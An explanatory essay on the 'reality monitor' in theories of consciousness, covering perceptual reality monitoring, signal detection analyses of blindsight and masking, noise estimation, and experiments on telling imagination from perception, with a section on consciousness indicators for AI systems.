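# What a Reality Monitor Discriminates: Noise, Imagination, Self-Caused Activity and Unreliable Input

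## What a reality monitor is and how it enters theories of consciousness

A reality monitor is a mechanism that classifies activity in a perceptual system by whether it reflects the world as it is now. Psychologists and neuroscientists hypothesize that the brain has one because the brain cells that respond to a thing can also become active when the thing is absent. Some theorists also hold that a person consciously perceives something only when the monitor classifies the corresponding activity in the right way. Since 2023 the idea has also been part of a checklist for judging whether an artificial system might be conscious. However, researchers do not all describe the monitor as doing the same task.

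Suppose that a group of cells in someone's visual cortex that normally signals a red dot is firing. The most obvious cause is a red dot in front of the person, but the activity could also have outlasted a dot that vanished a second ago. The person may be expecting, picturing, remembering or dreaming of a dot, or the cells may be firing at random. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, list the same sources of activity for perceptual systems in general.

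All of these alternatives are plausible. Cells fire spontaneously all the time, and Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, cites work in which face-selective neurons spontaneously reached the firing rates that an actual face evokes. When people remember several objects for ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can still decode the objects and their positions from visual areas, although the brain may have recoded them in the meantime. An expected stimulus can activate its own representation before it arrives. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, review similar overlap between perception and mental imagery, dreaming and hallucination. In all these cases the cells represent a red dot, but the person would be wrong to conclude that one is there. Michel concludes that similar neural events must sometimes have different effects on thought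 and action, so something has to come between perception and belief.

Activity that the dot itself produces in the normal way is world-caused. Activity that comes from imagination, memory, expectation or dreaming is top-down, because it begins at later stages of processing and runs back towards the senses. Spontaneous noise is activity that neither a stimulus nor a top-down process produced. The vanished dot is hard to classify because a dot did cause the activity, but if the person is holding the dot in mind, a memory process now sustains it.

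### Higher-order theories and perceptual reality monitoring

The firing of the red-dot cells is a first-order representation, a state that represents something in the world. A higher-order representation represents another representation, for example as accurate or as internally generated. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that conscious experience requires a higher-order representation. Their defenders often start from the argument that if a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of being in it, and that being aware of something means representing it, so a conscious state requires a representation of that state. Butlin and colleagues say the argument's weakness is the word "aware", which must have a single sense that makes both premises true. Someone who thinks a person can be conscious of a dot without being aware of seeing it will reject the first premise.

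Theorists in this family disagree about what the higher-order representation is. In some philosophical versions, it is a thought about one's own mental state. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau replaced this thought with the output of a reality monitor in his perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM). According to PRM, a perceptual state is conscious when a reality monitor classifies it as, roughly, a reliable indication of how things are now. The monitor works automatically, without introspection or explicit reasoning, which is why Phillips and Brown, in their review of Lau's book *In Consciousness We Trust*, call PRM a "de-intellectualized" higher-order theory. A closely related theory is Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space theory (HOSS), which holds that awareness is an inference about whether the perceptual system contains any content.

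Lau presents PRM as a middle position between global and local theories. Global theories hold that a representation is conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and report. Local theories hold that certain activity in sensory areas is enough. Like global theories, PRM holds that sensory activity is not enough, since the monitor, which Lau places in the prefrontal cortex, must also classify it. But PRM does not require wide availability, which Lau regards as a frequent consequence of consciousness.

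A 2006 experiment by Lau and Passingham is part of the case against global theories. As Butlin and colleagues describe it, participants had to identify a shape that a second image, the mask, made hard to see, then say whether they had seen it or guessed. In two of the masking conditions they identified the shape equally well but reported seeing it more often in one than in the other. Higher-order theorists infer that conscious perception can vary while performance stays the same, which would be surprising if consciousness consisted in making information widely available for use. This inference holds only if the reports tracked experience. Participants who were more cautious about answering "seen" in one condition would produce the same data, and Phillips and Brown raise that kind of worry about studies that rely on asking subjects whether they saw anything.

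### The parts of the mechanism

Michel gives the most explicit account of how the monitor could work. He calls it the discriminator, after the part of a generative adversarial network that learns to tell real data from artificial samples produced by another network, the generator. In the analogy, the sensory systems correspond to the generator.

Some signals never reach the monitor because they are too weak or too brief, or because they have no route to it. The output cells of the retina, for example, do not connect to it directly. The signals that do arrive are either externally or internally generated, and Michel divides the internal ones into noise and top-down activity. He describes the monitor's main function as keeping internally generated signals from having the effects on thought and behaviour that externally caused signals should have. To do this, it probably combines several cues,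 including predictability, control and, perhaps most importantly, the ratio of signal to noise, meaning how far current activity departs from the average background. Control is a cue because if the red-dot activity changes whenever the person decides it should, the person is more likely to be producing it. This cue is misleading on its own, since people also change what they see by moving their eyes.

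The most distinctive part of the proposal is the monitor's output, which works like a pointer in computing, a symbol that refers to a location in memory without copying what the location holds. Suppose the red-dot activity sits at address 101. The monitor issues a representation that refers to address 101 and adds a qualification, which Michel puts into words as "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output does not represent redness or a dot, but a system that needs those details can follow the pointer to them. Phillips and Brown compare this to following a hyperlink. The output is still a higher-order representation, because it is about a first-order state and characterises that state as reliable or not. Michel infers that if the monitor is in the prefrontal cortex, activity there should reveal whether a person is conscious of a stimulus but need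 not reveal which stimulus.

The pointer goes to a general system for forming beliefs. When that system follows a pointer that qualifies activity 101 as reflecting the world, the person acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is there. Michel calls this disposition "stubborn", as it persists even after the person learns from someone else that there is no dot. Philosophers call this feature of experience assertoric force, meaning an experience's tendency to make its subject believe that things are as it presents them. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

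On Michel's account, a person consciously represents a feature when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to the relevant state, and unconsciously represents it when the monitor does not. If a red dot is in plain view and the right cells are firing, but a fault keeps their activity from engaging the monitor, the person has no awareness of seeing a dot and no inclination to believe one is there. Michel concludes that the person does not consciously see the dot in any sense, although the activity may still count as unconscious seeing. Someone sympathetic to local theories will reply that the case shows only a failure to notice or report an experience, and the thought experiment by itself does not answer this objection.

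Following Lau, Michel also describes a robot with noisy colour sensors, a monitor and a rational belief system. If the monitor wrongly classified a burst of sensor noise as reflecting the world, the robot could report that it knew that nothing red was present but still felt an urge to believe otherwise. Michel conjectures that such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like, though much of the engineering is missing. Phillips and Brown object that Lau says little about the monitor's computations beyond the analogy with adversarial networks, and doesn't specify whether it classifies the activity of single neurons, of populations or of a whole processing hierarchy. They also ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex deal with sensory noise, since their senses are presumably as noisy as human ones. If those animals filter noise by other means, defenders of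 PRM need a reason to deny that those means produce consciousness too.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The signal-to-noise ratio belongs to signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists widely use to model perceptual decisions. Suppose the monitor receives a single number, the total activity of the red-dot cells over a fraction of a second. When no dot is present, the number varies around a low average, because the cells fire at random. When a dot is present, the number varies around a higher average. Plotting how often each value occurs in each case gives two overlapping bell-shaped curves. A value in the overlap could have come from either case, so no rule can classify every such value correctly.

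Two quantities describe the monitor's situation. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation:

d′ = (average with a dot − average without a dot) / standard deviation

The criterion is the value above which the monitor classifies the signal as a dot. If d′ is 2 and the criterion is halfway between the averages, the monitor detects about 84% of the dots and raises a false alarm about 16% of the time when there is no dot. If the criterion drops by one standard deviation, detections rise to about 98%, but false alarms rise to 50%. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a larger d′.

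The criterion can also become misplaced if it stays fixed while the curves shift. If the cells become more excitable and both curves move up by one standard deviation, d′ is still 2, but a monitor that keeps its old criterion now has a false alarm rate of 50%. Michel thinks such errors are likely, because a monitor could hardly track the exact distribution of noise across the whole perceptual system and would have to rely on assumptions.

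In the example, the lower curve represented random firing, but it could instead represent the activity produced by imagined dots. The same formula would then give a d′ for telling imagined dots from perceived ones. A monitor might be good at one of these discriminations and poor at the other. The set of alternatives from which a monitor separates real perception is its contrast class, and a claim that some system "monitors reality" is incomplete until someone specifies that class.

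### Indicators for artificial systems

Butlin and colleagues, a group of nineteen that includes both Fleming and Michel, brought PRM into the assessment of AI. As a working hypothesis, they assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They then ask what the leading scientific theories would require of a machine, and turn these requirements into "indicator properties". On this method, a system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single one is decisive.

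Three of the indicators concern the monitor and its surroundings. HOT-1 is "Generative, top-down or noisy perception modules". The reasoning is that a monitor is needed only where perceptual activity can have several sources. HOT-2 is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise", where "metacognitive" means directed at the system's own states. Butlin and colleagues regard HOT-2 as the main necessary condition that theories such as PRM and HOSS impose.

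HOT-3 requires "agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system", together with "a strong disposition to update beliefs in accordance with the outputs of metacognitive monitoring". One reason for this requirement is assertoric force, meaning that the conscious experiences in question dispose us to believe what they present. Butlin and colleagues also argue that a label inside a machine means "real" because the system as a whole tends to treat what carries the label as real when it reasons and acts, not because an engineer gave it that name. A classifier whose outputs the rest of the system never used would therefore not be a reality monitor, however accurate it was. A further indicator, HOT-4, concerns why experiences feel the way they do and does not bear on the monitor's task. A partly different group of twenty authors, again led by Butlin and Long, restated the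 approach in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that appeared in print in 2026.

### Four descriptions of the job

To apply HOT-2, we need to know what the monitor must discriminate, and the literature contains four descriptions that sort the causes of the red-dot activity differently. In Phillips and Brown's summary of Lau, the monitor separates stimulus-driven activity from noise, so random firing is the clearest case to reject and the status of a vividly imagined dot is uncertain. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026), the error to avoid is mistaking simulation for reality, so the imagined dot is the central case and random firing is no longer the target. Michel gives two descriptions. In one, the monitor holds back whatever is internally generated, which groups the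 imagined dot with random firing and separates both from the real dot. In the other, it monitors the reliability of sensory signals, so a real dot in thick fog can rank below a real dot in clear air, although the world caused the activity in both cases.

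## Telling a signal from spontaneous noise

Cells that signal a red dot sometimes fire when no dot is present. The simplest task for a reality monitor is to distinguish firing driven by a stimulus from random firing, or spontaneous noise. This distinction doesn't cover someone vividly picturing a dot, because the cells are then neither responding to a stimulus nor firing at random.

### Why the monitor must estimate the noise

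To tell a signal from spontaneous noise, the monitor needs an estimate of how active the cells are without a stimulus, and of how much that activity varies. Twenty spikes a second is strong evidence of a dot if the cells usually fire twice a second when nothing is there, but no evidence if they usually fire at twenty. Michel quotes the psychologist Roger Shepard, who wrote in 1981 that the absolute level of neural activity depends on the state of the perceiver's own system as well as on the stimulus, so relative rates may be a better guide to the world. The brain might learn its estimate of baseline activity or have it built in, and in either case the estimate can be wrong.

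The monitor described earlier detects 84% of dots and has a false alarm rate of 16%. It would have these rates if its signal had a mean of 0 without a dot and 2 with one, a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and a criterion of 1, halfway between the means. If something then halved all the activity, the mean with a dot would fall to 1, the mean without one would stay at 0, and both standard deviations would fall to 0.5. Sensitivity would still be 2, because the distance between the means and the spread around them would both have halved. The monitor would do exactly as well as before if it lowered its criterion to 0.5. If it kept the criterion at 1, it would detect only 50% of dots, and its false alarm rate would fall to about 2%.

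The person's ability to make a forced choice does not change. Suppose a dot appears in one of two intervals and the person has to pick which one. Choosing the interval with more activity requires no criterion, and with a sensitivity of 2 it gives the right answer about 92% of the time, both before and after the halving. So someone whose monitor has the wrong estimate could deny seeing half of the dots and still pick the right interval for nearly all of them.

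### Blindsight

This combination resembles blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual information enters the cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but perform above chance when they have to guess about stimuli there. Their accuracy can exceed 80%, according to extracts from Lau and Passingham in Bownds's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006).

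Lau proposed in 2008 that blindsight patients have a monitor with an outdated estimate of noise. *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (Ko and Lau, 2012) develops the idea. It starts from the finding that these patients use an unusually conservative criterion to detect targets, and attributes this to a failure to update the brain's statistics about its own signals. In Michel's summary, the lesion weakens both noise and signals, but the monitor still uses its old estimate of the noise. It therefore rejects a signal that now stands out clearly from the background, because the signal is weak by the old standard. Michel also cites experiments in which blindsight patients could not bet accurately on their answers about stimuli in the blind field, as one would expect if the system that judges signals has the wrong model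 of them.

The example above understates the deficit, since a patient who detected half of all dots would not claim to be blind. This is partly because the example sets average noise at zero, which halving cannot lower. If the means are instead 2 without a dot and 4 with one, and the criterion is 3, halving everything brings the means down to 1 and 2. The monitor then detects about 2% of dots and almost never raises a false alarm, although sensitivity has not changed. The example also overstates the patient's sensitivity, because a real lesion destroys information as well as weakening activity. Finally, the account needs to explain why the monitor keeps its old criterion, since patients can live with a lesion for years, which seems long enough to learn a new noise level.

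A rival explanation of blindsight is that patients do see something faintly but are reluctant to say so. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* discusses this explanation and cites studies in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four levels of clarity instead of answering yes or no. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* reports results for one patient, SL, who had to say whether a stimulus was light or dark grey. When the stimuli were easy to distinguish, she almost always reported some experience, and she was right on 66% of the trials where she reported a brief glimpse and 77% of those where she reported seeing the stimulus almost clearly. When the stimuli were hard to distinguish, she reported no experience on 79% of trials, and her accuracy on those trials was at chance (50%).

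The rival explanation predicts SL's results, but almost all the trials without experience involved difficult stimuli, where she may have had little information to use anyway. More fundamentally, both sides accept a conservative criterion. Ko and Lau think it is part of the mechanism that determines what the patient experiences, whereas their opponents think it governs only what the patient is willing to report. Hit rates and false alarm rates are the same on either view, so signal detection theory cannot distinguish between them.

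### Equal accuracy with different reports

The same problem affects the masking experiment that higher-order theorists cite against global theories. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) varied the delay between the onset of a shape, either a square or a diamond, and the onset of a mask. As this delay increases, accuracy in such tasks first falls and then recovers, so a short and a long delay can yield the same accuracy. Accuracy was matched at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but volunteers were more likely to say they had guessed when the delay was 33 milliseconds.

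Brain scans showed more activity at the longer delay in one area, the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly between the delays, but was higher on correct trials than incorrect ones. Lau and Passingham concluded that the prefrontal cortex matters for the subjective side of perception, and that earlier studies may have linked parietal activity to consciousness only because people usually perform better when they are conscious of a stimulus.

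The noise-estimation account can explain the behaviour. Naming the shape depends on how far apart the signals for squares and diamonds are, while answering "seen" depends on whether activity passes the monitor's criterion. The delay could therefore affect one without the other. However, the experiment did not measure anyone's estimate of noise.

In *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, Maniscalco and Lau (2016) replicated the difference in reports, as did Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*. In Jannati and Di Lollo's version, thirty students were equally accurate at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds (p = .57) but reported seeing the shape less often at 35 (p < .005).

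Jannati and Di Lollo nevertheless reject the original interpretation. They argue that at the short delay, the visual system fuses the shape and the mask into a single image, in which the shape is hard to see but four small black triangles show where its edges are. At the long delay, people see the shape directly. Accuracy in the two conditions would then match only because two different cues happen to be equally useful. To remove the extra cue, they asked 22 new participants which side of a dot pattern had a dot missing. They found two pairs of delays with matched accuracy, and reports of awareness did not differ in either pair. In a third experiment, they told eleven participants to press "seen" if they *thought* they had seen the target, instead of if they actually had, as in the earlier instruction. This small change raised reports of seeing considerably and left accuracy the same.

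It is also unclear whether accuracy was equal in the original masking experiment. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced-choice task that response bias could not distort. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a related test by Peters and Lau, who placed a tilted pattern in one of two intervals and had people report its tilt in each interval and bet on their answers. People's bets began to reflect their accuracy at about the same stimulus strength at which they could first identify the tilt, so there was no sign of performance without awareness. The difference in reports in the masking experiment is real, but it is weak evidence that two people with equal visual information can differ in what they consciously see.

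### Changing the noise

A more direct test is to change the noise and see whether judgements change with it. Rahnev and colleagues did this in 2012 with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil outside the head induces currents in the brain. Michel and *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* both report that stimulating the visual cortex during a discrimination task made people less accurate but more confident.

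This result follows if the monitor does not register the added noise, but it is puzzling if confidence simply measures the quality of the evidence. In a hypothetical task, a left-tilted pattern produces a signal averaging −1 and a right-tilted one a signal averaging +1, with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers according to the sign and is highly confident when the signal is more than 1.5 from zero in either direction. Accuracy is then 84%, and confidence is high on about 31% of trials. If stimulation doubles the standard deviation while the confidence rule stays the same, accuracy falls to 69%, but high confidence rises to 51% of trials because extreme values are more common. A monitor that registered the change would require more extreme values for high confidence.

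The effect also occurs without magnetic pulses. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added noise to the stimulus itself. They designed the display to mimic unbiased noise in brain areas that respond to motion, and recordings from monkeys confirmed that it did. Both humans and monkeys decided faster and with greater confidence. The researchers had predicted this from a model in which the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a bound. Noise makes the total reach the bound sooner. The model needs a rule that turns accumulated evidence into confidence without adjusting for the noise, but it doesn't need a reality monitor of the kind that PRM describes.

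Stimulating single brain sites suggests how limited any such monitor is. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reviews an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of motion and could sometimes decline to answer in return for a small, certain reward. Weak currents in the motion area V5/MT pushed their choices towards the direction that the stimulated cells respond to most, without reducing their overall confidence. The effect resembled a change in the visible motion together with a small increase in noise. So the later stages of visual processing treated activity from an electrode much as they would treat activity from a stimulus. If a monitor was at work, it compared the activity with its usual input and had no independent way to trace the cause.

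Natural changes in excitability provide a similar test without any stimulation. Visual cells respond more readily at some moments than at others. Researchers can estimate this from the strength of brain rhythms just before a stimulus, in particular the alpha rhythm of around ten cycles a second, which is weaker when excitability is high. Michel reviews several such studies. In detection tasks, people made more false alarms when excitability was high before the stimulus. In discrimination tasks, they gave higher confidence and visibility ratings at such moments, although they were no more accurate.

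Both findings fit a monitor whose criterion does not adjust to changes in excitability. When excitability rises, both curves shift upwards, so more noise crosses the fixed criterion and false alarms increase. Discrimination does not change, because it depends on the difference in activity between the cells for left and right tilts, and that difference stays the same when both become more active together. One could again object that excitability merely makes people readier to say "yes", but Iemi and Busch, whose work Michel cites, argue that the fluctuations bias what people perceive. If they are right, these studies are better evidence for the account than blindsight is, because the change in the noise is known in advance and the account predicts the direction of the error.

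Overconfidence in peripheral vision is harder to assess. In several studies, people made more false alarms and were too confident about stimuli far from where they were looking, an effect psychologists call subjective inflation. One explanation is that the monitor underestimates how noisy the periphery is, which would be the reverse of the blindsight case. For example, if means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 all double while the criterion stays at 1, sensitivity stays at 2, but hits rise from 84% to 93% and false alarms from 16% to 31%. But Michel notes that a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, rather than its size, could also produce the effect. Some mistaken estimate of noise will fit almost any bias, so the explanation is informative only where researchers can establish the monitor's assumptions independently. The peripheral studies do not yet do this.

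### Awareness as a judgement that something is there

These findings concern how a monitor sets its criterion, but not what it represents when it makes a decision. Fleming's *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020) gives one answer, HOSS. It proposes that the brain has a model of what could be causing its sensory activity, such as a left-tilted or a right-tilted pattern. Above the states of this model is an "awareness state", which ranges from absent to present and represents only how likely it is that the layers below have any content, not which pattern is there.

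In the formal version, X is the sensory activity, W is the perceptual state (nothing, left or right) and A is the awareness state (absent or present). The probability of presence comes from adding up all the perceptual states that could have produced the activity:

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ_W P(W | A) × P(X | W)

The sum matters because a person can be aware that something was there without knowing what it was, or can guess what it was without being aware of it. In one of Fleming's simulations, the cells for each tilt have an average activity of 0.5 when nothing is there, on an arbitrary scale, and 1.5 when their preferred pattern appears, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that on one trial the left cells are at 1 and the right cells at −1. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, as were the two tilts, the probability that a pattern is present is only 36%. But if there is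 one, the probability that it tilts left is 88%. The model would report seeing nothing and still make a good guess about the tilt, which is the combination that defines blindsight.

However, this result doesn't require a higher-order state. Fleming built on an earlier model in which "absent" is one more category alongside "left" and "right", and he says his model can also separate forced-choice answers from reports of awareness, as the earlier one did. He adds a hierarchy with an asymmetry. Many different states count as presence but very few as absence, so deciding that something is present typically requires a larger revision of the brain's beliefs about perceptual content than deciding that nothing is. Fleming proposes this as an explanation of "ignition", the surge of activity across frontal and parietal areas that brain scans show when people report seeing a stimulus. According to global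 workspace theory, the surge is the broadcast of the content to the rest of the brain.

The theories make different predictions about absence. Fleming argues that deciding nothing is there is also an inference, and that at the level of the awareness state it should involve as much activity as deciding something is there. He cites an experiment in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape had appeared. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons tracked "present" and "absent" decisions, with similar timing and strength. He reads the workspace theory as predicting that the prefrontal cortex would be inactive when there was nothing to broadcast. The experiment supports an active representation of absence, but the monkeys had learned to report absence, so the activity could reflect the demands of the task rather than awareness.

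In both HOSS and PRM, awareness depends on a judgement about perceptual activity, and that judgement need not copy the content. In HOSS, the awareness state represents whether there is any content at all, as opposed to absence or noise. Michel's monitor instead classifies a particular state as reflecting the world or as internally generated. A vividly imagined dot is content, so the 2020 version of HOSS allows it to count as "present", whereas Michel's monitor should mark it as internally generated. Fleming's claims are also more cautious. He mainly aims to explain how people produce reports of awareness, and he offers the idea that awareness itself uses the same machinery as a stronger reading. Even on that reading, he regards the higher-order inference as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, since first-order states also contribute to experience.

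Both theories need an estimate of noise. Fleming's simulations hold the noise fixed, but he says a real system would have to estimate it and suggests information from the body could help. For example, two people might be in a dark room, one with open eyes and one with closed eyes, with their visual cortices in the same state. Both hear that there may have been a faint flash. The person with closed eyes can be sure of not having seen it, because little visual information can get through closed eyelids. The monitor could therefore use eyelid position to determine how much weight to give the visual activity, whereas a criterion based on the activity alone would miss this difference.

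### Could averaging remove the noise?

The brain may have an easier way to deal with random firing, which is to average over many cells. Suppose a single red-dot cell is nearly useless, with a sensitivity of 0.2. If the cells fluctuate independently, averaging over N of them divides the standard deviation by √N. A hundred cells then have a sensitivity of 2, and ten thousand have a sensitivity of 20. At 20, the curves for dot and no dot hardly overlap, so almost any criterion between them will work. A simple pooling circuit would therefore make a reality monitor unnecessary for this task. Averaging would work even though, as Michel notes, face-selective neurons sometimes fire as strongly without a face as with one, because it reduces the effect of such misleading cells.

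The best reply is that cells do not fluctuate independently. If each pair of cells has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across all the cells cannot fall below ρ times the variance of a single cell. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the sensitivity of the average in this example approaches 2 but cannot exceed it, however many cells the brain includes. Changes in excitability are an extreme case because they raise the activity of many cells at once, and so raise the average. The average alone does not show how much of the rise came from a stimulus. A circuit might correct for this by comparing the red-dot cells with neighbours that do not respond to red dots, but it would then be using the neighbours to estimate the background.

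So averaging does not remove the need for an estimate of noise, but it is much less clear that the estimate has to involve a higher-order representation. A radio with automatic gain control adjusts to the strength of its input without representing any signal as reliable or unreliable, and a circuit in the visual cortex could similarly scale each cell's activity by the recent activity around it. Defenders of a monitor can point out that people use the result not only to detect dots but also to judge how confident to be and whether anything was there at all, across very different contents. But the model that treats "absent" as one more perceptual category can also produce some of these judgements, so random noise alone gives a limited reason to posit a higher-order monitor.

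Imagination is a stronger reason to look beyond averaging. When someone pictures a red dot, a top-down process can activate many cells together, in a pattern that overlaps with the pattern a real dot produces. Averaging over those cells would preserve the imagined signal and might make it clearer.

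## Telling perception from imagination

An imagined red dot and a perceived one both give the visual system organised content. To distinguish perception from imagination, rather than from random firing, the monitor has to identify where the content came from.

People face a similar question about their memories, such as whether they locked the door or only pictured themselves locking it. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* keeps the term "reality monitoring" for judgements about memory, which Johnson and Raye reviewed in 1981, and uses "reality testing" for judgements about present experience. In the framework Johnson and her colleagues later developed, memories have no label that gives their source. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* lists the cues people use instead, including the amount of sensory detail, contextual information, and traces of the mental work that imagining requires.

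*Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* (2022) describes a typical experiment. Sixteen people read the names of objects and pictured each one. After half of the names, they also saw a photo of the object. Later, in a brain scanner, they read the names again and said whether they had seen a photo of each object. Activity in areas that process visual information was associated with answering yes, while activity in areas linked to thinking about oneself was associated with answering no.

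People can make mistakes in this task without having been confused at the time. Someone can know that they are only picturing a photo and still remember it a week later as one they saw. The theories of consciousness discussed here require a monitor that classifies current activity, so memory experiments can suggest which cues it might use but cannot show that it exists.

### Why imagination creates the problem

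The brain probably doesn't keep perception and imagination in separate places, which would make them easy to tell apart. Dijkstra and colleagues explain why in their 2026 paper. Suppose someone imagines turning a couch in various ways to see whether it will fit through a door. This is useful only if the imagined couch changes its appearance as a real one would. Through long experience of seeing and handling objects, the brain has learned how they look when they turn, so imagination needs access to that knowledge.

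The brain could provide access through a complete duplicate of its perceptual system, used only for imagining. The duplicate would cause no confusion, since any activity in it would come from imagining. But it would have to contain everything the original had learned, which Dijkstra and colleagues consider possible in theory but very inefficient.

Copying only the representation of the couch into a separate system would take fewer resources. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game. The photo records the state of the game, but nobody can use it to work out what happens next, because it leaves out the structure that runs the game. The copied representation would likewise lack the learned connections that determine how the couch looks from another angle.

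The third option is to run the simulation in the perceptual system itself. Imagination can then use everything perception has learned, but the location of the activity no longer shows whether a couch is there, so this is the only one of the three arrangements that creates a need for a monitor.

Recordings from single cells now support the idea that seeing and imagining use some of the same neurons. Brain scans had already shown that both activate the same regions, but scans average over many thousands of neurons, so separate but neighbouring sets of cells could have produced the overlap. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (*Science*, April 2026), Wadia and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Replays Sight to Create Mental Images*, they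 recorded 714 neurons from 16 patients in the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

About 80% of the cells that responded to images followed an axis code. Each object has a position in a space whose dimensions are visual features, and each cell fires more the further an object lies in that cell's preferred direction. Six of the patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-coding cells that Wadia and colleagues recorded during this task, 43 became active again and followed the same code. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity. Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) reports that when they tried to pick out the imagined object from the full set of images, their wrong picks were similar objects, such as a pot instead of a teacup.

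However, most of the axis-coding cells did not reactivate, so the reuse is partial. It may also vary between stages of processing. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a study in which imagining rich scenes or an inner dialogue overlapped most with perception at later stages, after the brain has turned sensation into meaning.

If imagination left some parts of the perceptual system inactive, a monitor could treat activity in those parts as a sign of perception. Some researchers propose that imagination often uses only a spatial outline, in which case fine sensory detail would indicate perception. Dijkstra and colleagues reply that imagination sometimes needs the detail. After food poisoning, for example, a person can recall the meal in detail to work out which other foods look or taste similar to the one responsible, and avoid them. People may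 also imagine details that they don't need, such as the colour of a couch.

Top-down control has similar exceptions. Images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and people exercise control over perception whenever they direct their attention to something. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore regard both detail and control as evidence that a monitor would have to weigh differently depending on the task. But a monitor that relied on a single imperfect cue might still be right nearly all the time, so experiments are needed to show which cues people use.

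### Perky's experiment

In the best-known experiment, from 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain place on a wall while a hidden projector cast faint images of the same objects there. None of them noticed the projected images. Dijkstra and Fleming quote the comment "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real" in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023).

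Perky's result suggests that people use their intention to imagine as a cue. They know that they are trying to picture an object, so when a matching image appears, they attribute it to their own efforts. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* reviews some of the later experiments, which gave mixed results. Segal and Fusella found that mental imagery made people less sensitive to real stimuli, especially when both involved the same sense. Farah and Smith found that imagery could make a stimulus easier to detect. Dijkstra and Fleming describe how the effect steadily declined over the years and eventually reversed.

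These experiments did not all measure the same thing. Imagery that lowers sensitivity makes people lose information about the stimulus, whereas Perky's participants seem to have had the information and attributed it to the wrong source. Most later studies also tested each person many times, which is a problem because once participants realise that real stimuli may appear, they attend to the screen and become more inclined to treat what they experience as real. In Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris adds that people who know what a study is testing tend to change their answers to what they think is correct.

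### One critical trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided these problems by asking each participant about reality only once. They recruited 400 people online and had them look at flickering visual noise while imagining a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) tilted left or right. After each trial, participants rated how vivid their imagery was from 1 to 5, where 5 meant as vivid as real seeing. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was just about detectable. For some participants it had the same tilt as the grating they were imagining, and for others it was perpendicular. After rating their imagery, participants said whether there had been a grating on the screen or whether any grating they saw was their imagination.

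The experiment compared three models. In each, X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagination, P is the signal the person judges to be real or imagined, and I is the vividness the person reports. α is the weight given to the stimulus.

Separation: P = X and I = V

Discounting: P = αX − V and I = V

Mixing: P = I = V + αX

Each signal has one value for left-tilted gratings and another for right-tilted ones, so imagination and perception affect each other only if the tilts match. In all three models, the person answers "real" when P exceeds a fixed value, which Dijkstra and Fleming call the reality threshold.

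For example, suppose imagination contributes 2, the real grating contributes 1, α is 1 and the threshold is 2.5. If the tilts match, P is 1 in the separation model, −1 in the discounting model and 3 in the mixing model, so only the mixing model produces the answer "real". If the tilts are perpendicular, the mixing model's values are 2 for the imagined tilt and 1 for the real one, both below the threshold.

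The models therefore make different predictions about the tenth trial. If the signals are separate, whether the tilts match should make no difference. If people discount what they intend to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a match should make them less likely to answer "real", and those who answer "imagined" should report more vivid imagery. The mixing model predicts that a match should make people more likely to answer "real", and that those who do should report more vivid imagery.

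The results fit the mixing model. After exclusions, 272 participants remained. Of those whose imagined grating matched the real one, 41% judged it to be real, compared with 25% when the two were perpendicular (p = .002). In the matching condition, people who answered "real" gave an average vividness rating of 3.12, compared with 2.16 for those who answered "imagined". The difference in the perpendicular condition was in the same direction but smaller, and was not significant.

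Participants who saw a real grating may have mistakenly rated its vividness instead of the vividness of their imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment, in which no grating ever appeared. In the final sample of 339, people who wrongly reported a grating still gave higher vividness ratings than people who did not (2.80 against 2.29, p = .013).

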